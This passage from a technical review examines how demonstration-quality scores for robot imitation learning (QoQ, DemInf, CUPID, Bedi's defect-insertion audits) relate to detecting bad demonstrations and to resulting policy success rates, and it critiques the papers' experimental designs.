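| Recurrent cloning | 76.0% | 82.7% | 67.2% | 66.2% |

Under the revised test, the diffusion policy's ten-point gain became a one-point loss. Part of the change may come from no longer reporting the best saved version, since the best of 20 versions that each have a true success rate of 80% will typically score about 90% on 50 rollouts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the diffusion policy trained on all the data scored higher under the revised test. Since Xu and colleagues changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

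### Inserting known defects

Human recordings don't come with labels showing which demonstrations are harmful, so Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, inserted defects into 40% of the demonstrations in a simple simulated pick-and-place task. Bedi measured how well a score detects defects as the probability that it ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, where 0.5 is chance. Bedi trained each policy on 150 demonstrations, which separates the effect of quality from that of quantity.

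An outlier detector found subtle defects, such as tremors and noisy actions, with a detection score of 0.97. Filtering with it raised the policy's success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% from clean data. The smoothness score detected these defects no better than chance, yet the policy still succeeded 70.0% of the time with that score's filtering. These success rates aren't a reliable way to rank the scores, because each method had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

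The more harmful defect was releasing the object while carrying it:

| Selection | Detection | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 36.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Outlier detector | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Similarity to nearest neighbors | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7% |

Only the nearest-neighbor score clearly helped. It closed 45% of the gap to clean data by these figures, although the paper says a third. Agreement with the average path also detected the defect fairly well but barely improved the policy. Bedi suggests this is because the average includes the defective demonstrations. He also acknowledges that he chose a defect that is hard to detect from actions alone.

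Bedi repeated the test in a more realistic simulator in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026). Defective recordings lasted 500 steps and successful ones about 325, and several quality scores detected the defect perfectly. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, one of those scores did worse than chance (0.44) because it had depended on length.

The best remaining detector, which measured when the gripper first opened, scored 0.80 at detecting the defect, but its policy succeeded just 13.3% of the time. A score based on path similarity had a lower detection score, 0.64, and a policy success rate of 90.0%. Across seven scores, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between detection and policy success, while the values in its table give 0.07, and neither differs meaningfully from zero.

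We can't tell how much any of the quality scores contributed to these success rates, because the selections weren't compared with a random subset of the same size. The dataset had 16 clean and 64 defective demonstrations, and each selection kept 60 of the 80. Even a perfect ranking would keep 44 defective ones, reducing their share only from 80% to 73%. Yet one selection raised the policy's success rate from 3.3% to 91.1%. A policy that outputs an average gripper command might switch from open to closed after a small change in the mix of demonstrations, which would also explain the large differences between some runs.

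### Why the original papers found larger gains

The largest gains come from datasets with more serious problems than robomimic's successful recordings. *Quality over Quantity* tested QoQ on Can-Paired, where half of the demonstrations deliberately fail. QoQ used ten successful demonstrations for validation and kept as many demonstrations as there were successes in the dataset. About 99% of the state-action pairs it kept came from successful trajectories. The policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. This is good evidence that the score can identify failures, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can distinguish skilled operators from less skilled ones who also succeed.

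Sojib and colleagues found their largest gains on Layman2, where non-experts' recordings contain many repeated attempts. For policies trained on object positions rather than images, keeping the half of the recordings with the lowest spectral power raised success from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. On robomimic's Square task, the same selection changed success from 87% to 90% without images and from 87% to 85% with them. They didn't train policies on random halves for comparison, but a smaller dataset alone is unlikely to produce the Layman2 gains. This suggests that dropping the longest recordings helps when many contain failed attempts.

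Their Layman2 results also show the limits of quality labels. On Can, selecting by spectral power and selecting by the labels both gave an average quality of 2.67 out of 3, the highest possible when keeping half of the data. Both selections must have kept nearly all of the top-rated demonstrations, so they differed mainly in which middle-rated ones they added. But the policy trained on the spectral selection succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the label-based selection.

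Hejna and colleagues did compare DemInf's selection with a random half of the demonstrations in their real-robot tests. In the two tasks with a Franka arm, half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, and DemInf's selection beat the random half on both. On the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations did slightly better than training on DemInf's selection. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the policy needed the extra data to learn to interpret images, even though much of it was poor. With image-based policies on robomimic, they report gains of 5% to 10% over training on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues tested neither DemInf nor image-based policies, so their results don't contradict these findings.

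CUPID's results on Square agree with CuraEval's. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration from that task hurt the policy. Their gains on robomimic came mainly from the two-armed Transport task, on which Xu and colleagues tested only a diversity score. But when Sojib and colleagues ran CUPID in eight settings, policies trained on its selections averaged 53% success, compared with 58% without selection.

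A score based on rollouts can also capture how a demonstration's value changes with the robot's working conditions, even when the demonstrator's skill stays the same. Agia and colleagues trained a robot to put a bin under a shelf, with twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of lifting it. They then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding failed. The original policy always slid the bin and never succeeded, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf gave the lifting demonstrations lower scores because they were more varied, and policies trained on its selections kept sliding the bin.

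In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) select simulated demonstrations to supplement real ones and report gains of 35 to 80 percentage points over training on all the data. They argue that CUPID can choose redundant demonstrations, so their method also favors demonstrations that affect the rollouts in different ways. However, much of the problem in these tests is the difference between simulation and reality, which has little to do with operator skill.

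### What this means for estimating expertise

Xu and colleagues didn't test ILEED or any other method that infers expertise from demonstrator identities, but their results suggest that ranking demonstrators correctly, as ILEED did with the chess players, isn't enough to show that the estimates improve a policy. The large gains for LEOS-IL also came from data in which much of the behavior was very poor. That data is closer to the data in QoQ's test than to robomimic's successful human recordings.

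Weighting demonstrations, as ILEED does, may work better than dropping some of them because it could keep some of the coverage that a smaller dataset loses. This advantage shrinks as the weights approach zero. None of the selection experiments here compares dropping demonstrations with giving the same ones a lower weight.

A fair test of ILEED would include a run with the operator labels shuffled between recordings. If the gain remained, it couldn't come from knowing which operators were skilled. Another run could weight recordings by duration alone. Both runs would need a fixed rule for choosing the final policy. ILEED's gains of up to eight points on Square are smaller than the 11-point difference that Xu and colleagues saw when they changed their test.

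Operator identities could also make the other scores more reliable. If each operator supplied 50 demonstrations and the errors in the CUPID scores were independent, averaging each operator's scores would reduce the noise by a factor of about seven. But the errors probably aren't independent, because all the scores come from the same policy and rollouts.
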